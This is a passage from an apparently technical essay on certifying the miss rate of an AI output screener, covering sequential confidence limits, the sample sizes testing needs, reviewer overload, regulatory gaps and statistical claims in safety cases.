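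The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the miss rate is acceptable. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, therefore separate certified methods from those that merely haven't been ruled out. They compute upper and lower limits on the average miss probability so far. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the limits are correct at every moment, even if the data shift and the user decides when to stop after seeing the results. A method counts as certified only when its upper limit is below the permitted rate.

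Certification is slow when the miss rate is near the limit. In 1,000 simulated runs of 3,000 steps, a method whose miss rate was exactly at its limit was certified in only one. Li and Zhu prove that the number of observations needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the distance between the miss rate and the limit. Because ACI steers its miss rate towards the target, the company would have to permit a rate slightly above 1%.

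*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for the sample size needed to test an AI system. For 95% confidence, estimating a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,540 random cases, and to within a tenth of a point about 38,400. At 500 checks a day, the first estimate takes about 3 days and the second about 77. These figures apply to a single test of fixed size, and a monitor that allows repeated looks at the results needs more cases.

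### When the reviewers are full

In ACI's proof, every full set counts as a success, but the output is safe only if someone reviews or withholds it. Suppose the reviewers can check 500 outputs a day, and the classifier fails and 9,900 need review. If the company releases the other 9,400 unchecked, none of them count as misses, so the guarantee holds while harmful answers reach users. If the company withholds them, most users get no answer.

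The company therefore needs a rule for outputs that nobody has time to review. Withholding them is a reasonable default for a chatbot that helps with essays, but if a chatbot advises on treating poisoning, a missing answer can also do harm, and a referral to an emergency line would be safer. A running quota like the inspection line's would need such a rule too, and an alarm needs a rule for what happens after it goes off. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which monitors answer sets in a question-answering system, limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm, but its guarantee does not cover recovery after an alarm.

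### What a safety case can claim

Regulation offers little help in choosing the 1%. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds that neither the EU's AI Act nor the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST gives a number for acceptable risk or a technical method for checking it. The paper contrasts this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10^(−9) per hour of operation.

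The screener's 100 misses a day come to about four an hour. Most are far less serious than a flight-control failure, but no coverage test could show a rate as low as the aviation figure for the few that are comparable. Establishing that figure with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years.

Levy and Perl propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the conditions of use. Tests would then have to establish an upper limit on the system's failure probability that is below the acceptable level. These tests use random disturbances and exclude deliberate attacks, so they wouldn't detect an opponent who waits for a quiet period. If an authority set a 1% limit for screeners under such a rule, it would also have to specify the period and the outputs over which to count errors.

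Developers can present statistical evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that assert safety directly from claims that safety holds only under certain constraints. All the guarantees here support claims of the second type. The table gives examples for the screener.

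| Claim | Support | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 3,003 of this month's 300,000 outputs get a wrong label | ACI's bound | The company learns every true label, and the labels are correct |
| No day has more than 105 misses | ACI with its level capped at 0.02 | The same |
| The next output has at most a 3% chance of a miss | Weighted conformal prediction | Outputs are independent and their distribution moves by at most 0.1 a day |
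| The average miss probability so far is below 1.5% | Sequential confidence limits | Random checks with correct labels, and enough of them |
| The screener never releases a catastrophic output | None of these methods | |

To support the last claim, the company would need other evidence, such as proof that the AI system can't produce that kind of output or that a second barrier would stop it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims, and recommends stating confidence in them as a probability. ACI's bound is certain when its conditions hold, so the doubt is about whether they hold. If the company is only 90% sure that its labels are complete and correct, the bound can't justify more than 90% confidence in the monthly limit, however many outputs the screener has processed.
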